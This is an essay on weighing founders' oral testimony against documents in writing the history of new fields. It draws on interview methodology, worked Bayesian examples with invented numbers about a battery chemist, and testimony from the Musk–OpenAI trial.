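Management researchers have thought a lot about interviews because they often have no other way to learn how a company made a decision. Huber and Power (1985), in *Retrospective reports of strategic‐level managers*, reviewed common causes of error in managers' recollections and offered guidelines for reducing them. They and later writers mainly advise asking several people, asking about concrete events, letting people say they don't remember, and keeping to recent periods where possible.

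Asking several informants helps only if their mistakes differ. Van Bruggen, Lilien and Kacker, in *Informants in organizational marketing research*, ask how many people a researcher needs, whom to choose and how to combine their answers. Suppose five people try to date the start of a project, and each is typically off by two years, early or late. If their errors are independent, the average of their answers is typically off by about eleven months (2 ÷ √5 years). But if they have all adopted a colleague's version that is a year late, the average will be a year late however many of them you ask. For a founder's story, the most useful informants are therefore people who left early, worked for a rival or turned down the grant application.

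Questions about events, such as "Who was there when you decided to apply for the grant?", are better than questions about attitudes because other people can confirm the answers. A founder asked "How worried were you about safety?" may consult her present opinion and mistake it for her earlier one.

Letting people answer freely also keeps the interviewer from suggesting an answer. "How did you come to choose this subject?" is safer than "Was it because of safety?" Leading questions can create memories, as with the film of the Dutch plane crash. An interviewer who accepts "I don't know" will get less material, but a larger share of it will be true.

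The advice to keep to recent periods is hard to follow with founders, because nobody knows which projects will become fields until years later. Researchers could instead ask people starting projects today to write down their reasons and forecasts and deposit them with an archive. Most of the projects would fail, but their founders' statements would still be useful, since historians rarely hear from founders whose fields never took off.

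It also helps to ask the same question again a few weeks later in the same words, because a vague question can produce the kind of disagreement that Golden debated with Miller and colleagues.

A historian does better to let a founder tell the whole story before asking about a document that contradicts it, because a witness who feels under attack will volunteer little. At the trial, Savitt questioned Musk about emails from 2015 in which Musk had discussed making OpenAI an ordinary for-profit company. In one he had written that a standard company with a parallel nonprofit was "probably better". Musk protested that the questions were "designed to trick me", Ortutay reports in *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial* (2026). Still, Bloomberg Law judged in *Musk’s Trial Against OpenAI Hits Some Rough Spots in First Week* (2026) that what came up during his three days of testimony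 cast some doubt on his version of events.

Two interviewers among Bärwolff and colleagues work more slowly. David Walden interviews people by email so he can do research between rounds and base new questions on what he finds. Andreu Veà, who has recorded internet pioneers, found that people left out many events even when they had time to think about the questions in advance. He sends each transcript to the speaker's former colleagues for comments, and has taken between a week and six years to finish an interview. The colleagues can catch mistakes, but once they have read the transcript, their memories are no longer independent of the speaker's. A historian who wants both corrections and independent accounts should interview everyone separately, keep the original recordings, and only then let them read each other's versions.

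Matthias Bärwolff gives an example of a conflict that interviews alone could not resolve. In 1969 the company BBN was building the switching computers for the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, while a group of researchers led by Steve Crocker designed the rules by which other computers would use it. Crocker says BBN stopped his group from having computers check each other's messages for errors. Walden, who worked at BBN, gives a very different version. Bärwolff thinks a historian can reach a reasonably sound account by comparing all the interviews with the group's numbered memos from the time.

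### A worked example with invented numbers

A calculation can show how much each piece of evidence should count. Suppose a chemist says she began work on a new kind of battery because she feared fires, and that her fear brought the field forward by three years. The numbers that follow are invented.

Before hearing from her, a historian thinks it equally likely that fear of fires was her motive and that it wasn't, so the odds are 1 to 1. If it was, she would say so in an interview with a probability of 95 percent. If it wasn't, she would still say so with a probability of 60 percent, because it is a respectable answer and she may have come to believe it. Her statement is therefore 0.95 ÷ 0.6, or 1.58, times more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. This number is the likelihood ratio. The historian multiplies the old odds by it to get the new odds:

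1 × 1.58 = 1.58

Odds of 1.58 to 1 correspond to a probability of 1.58 ÷ 2.58, or 61 percent. The interview has added only 11 percentage points, because she would probably have said the same thing either way.

Then the historian finds a memo about fires that she sent to a colleague two years before her first success. Suppose 30 percent of founders with this motive leave such a memo, compared with 3 percent of founders without it. The likelihood ratio is 10, the odds rise to 15.8 to 1 and the probability to 94 percent. The result changes with the inputs:

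| What changes | After the interview | After the interview and the memo |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61 percent | 94 percent |
| The historian starts at 20 percent | 28 percent | 80 percent |
| The historian starts at 80 percent | 86 percent | 98 percent |
| 90 percent of founders without the motive would claim it | 51 percent | 91 percent |
| 30 percent of founders without the motive would claim it | 76 percent | 97 percent |
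| The memo is a grant proposal with a ratio of only 2 | 61 percent | 76 percent |

The memo matters more than the interview in every row except the last, where they matter about equally. So a historian should spend more time checking when the founder wrote the memo, and for whom, than estimating how honest founders are.

Failing to find a memo is weaker evidence than finding one. Under the same assumptions, 70 percent of founders with the motive leave no memo, compared with 97 percent of those without it. The ratio is 0.72, which lowers the probability from 61 to 53 percent. It would fall much further if 90 percent of founders with the motive would have mentioned it in their letters, and the historian had all of this founder's letters and found no mention of it. Savitt pointed out that there was no record of a promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit forever, but this is hard to weigh because some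 of its founders preferred to discuss money in person and might not have recorded such a promise.

The chemist's second claim, that her fear brought the field forward by three years, depends on what rivals would have done as well as on her motive. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance each year that a rival group with other motives would have started the field without her. By the formula used for simultaneous discoveries, the chance that no rival would have done so for three years is 0.7<sup>3</sup>, or 34 percent. Multiplying this by the 94 percent for her motive gives a 32 percent chance that the claim is true.

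This is an upper limit, because the claim also requires that she would not have done the work for some other reason, and that the field grew out of her work. If those conditions are 70 and 80 percent probable, the claim's probability falls to 18 percent. More evidence of her motive, such as another memo, would hardly help, because even if the historian were certain of it, the claim could not be more than 34 percent probable. Studying her rivals would be more useful to someone defending her counterfactual claim, since the limit is 69 percent with a yearly chance of 10 percent for rivals, and 12 percent with a yearly chance of 50 percent.

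Multiplying the probabilities is also valid only if her motive and the rivals' progress are unrelated. If a series of battery fires in the news both frightened her and drew other chemists to the subject, rivals were more likely to arrive if her claim about motive is true. The probability would then be lower than 32 percent.

### Witnesses who repeat each other

Suppose a colleague from the chemist's laboratory also says the chemist did it because of fires. If the historian treats this as a second independent statement with the same ratio, the odds rise from 1.58 to 2.51 and the probability from 61 to 71 percent. With four such colleagues, the probability reaches 91 percent, and the five statements together would count for as much as the memo.

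But the colleagues may have learned the reason from her or from the same magazine profile. If they would repeat her story whether or not it was true, their statements have a ratio of 1, and the probability stays at 61 percent. The same applies when she repeats the story in ten more interviews, or when a survey paper cites one of them.

Most colleagues fall somewhere in between. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that a colleague is repeating her story and a 20 percent chance that he is speaking from his own memory, with the same error rates as hers. He would then have a 99 percent chance of confirming her account if it is true (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.95) and a 92 percent chance if it is false (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6). The likelihood ratio is 1.08, so his confirmation raises the probability that her account is true only from 61 to 63 percent.

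A colleague who contradicts her is much more informative, because he can't be repeating what she said. In this example, the chance that he contradicts her is 1 percent if her account is true and 8 percent if it is false, so a contradiction lowers the probability that her account is true from 61 to 17 percent. The drop should be smaller if he has a grudge or a rival claim. Still, an interviewer who speaks only to a founder's friends will miss the evidence that could change the result most.

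Documents can also depend on each other and on interviews. If the chemist reread her memo the evening before the interview and would have repeated it whatever her real motive, only the memo counts as evidence, and the probability is 91 percent instead of 94. The difference is small because most of the evidence came from the memo. It would be large if the document were instead a history she had written for the company's website.

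Agreement between opponents is stronger evidence, since neither wants to help the other. Musk and OpenAI's lawyer disagreed about almost everything, but both described Google as a main reason for Musk's interest in OpenAI. That claim is much more reliable than either side's explanation of why Google mattered to him.

### What only participants can supply

A founder's word raises the probability of her claim only from 50 to 61 percent, a likelihood ratio of 1.58, if she would probably make the claim whether or not it was true. Interviews are still worthwhile because she may also mention details she has little reason to invent. For example, she might say that her first cell caught fire during a visit by the dean, and name the person who put it out. People are usually right about details they bring up themselves, so the ratio for such a statement could be 10 or more. A historian can also check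 the story with the dean.

She can also tell the historian where to look. Nobody may have known that the memo existed until she mentioned that she used to write to a colleague about fires, so an interview that adds 11 points by itself can lead to a document that adds another 33. Bärwolff wrote that few of his interview notes went directly into his thesis, and that they helped him most by guiding his reading.

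Some documents are also hard to understand without an explanation from the person who wrote them. Brockman's diary contains half-sentences and unexplained plans, and OpenAI and Musk's lawyers interpret the same lines in opposite ways. Brockman has an interest in how people read them, but only he can say what he was thinking when he stopped mid-sentence. The historian can then check his explanation against the rest of the entry.

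Participants may be the only source for what left no written record, such as experiments that failed on the first day or the role of a student who had the idea and then left. They can also describe what it was like to work on a subject that nobody respected. *What oral historians and historians of science can learn from each other* (2019) recommends that historians of science read interviews as critically as they do scientists' autobiographies. But it also encourages oral historians, many of whom now study how people construct their life stories, to keep using interviews to find out what happened.

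Some conversations survive only in memory. When Altman told Musk in December 2018 that he would rather not discuss fundraising by email, Musk suggested meeting in San Francisco that Wednesday evening. If they met, the emails don't record what they said about money. Because they have since been on opposite sides of a lawsuit, anything they both remember about that evening would be worth believing.
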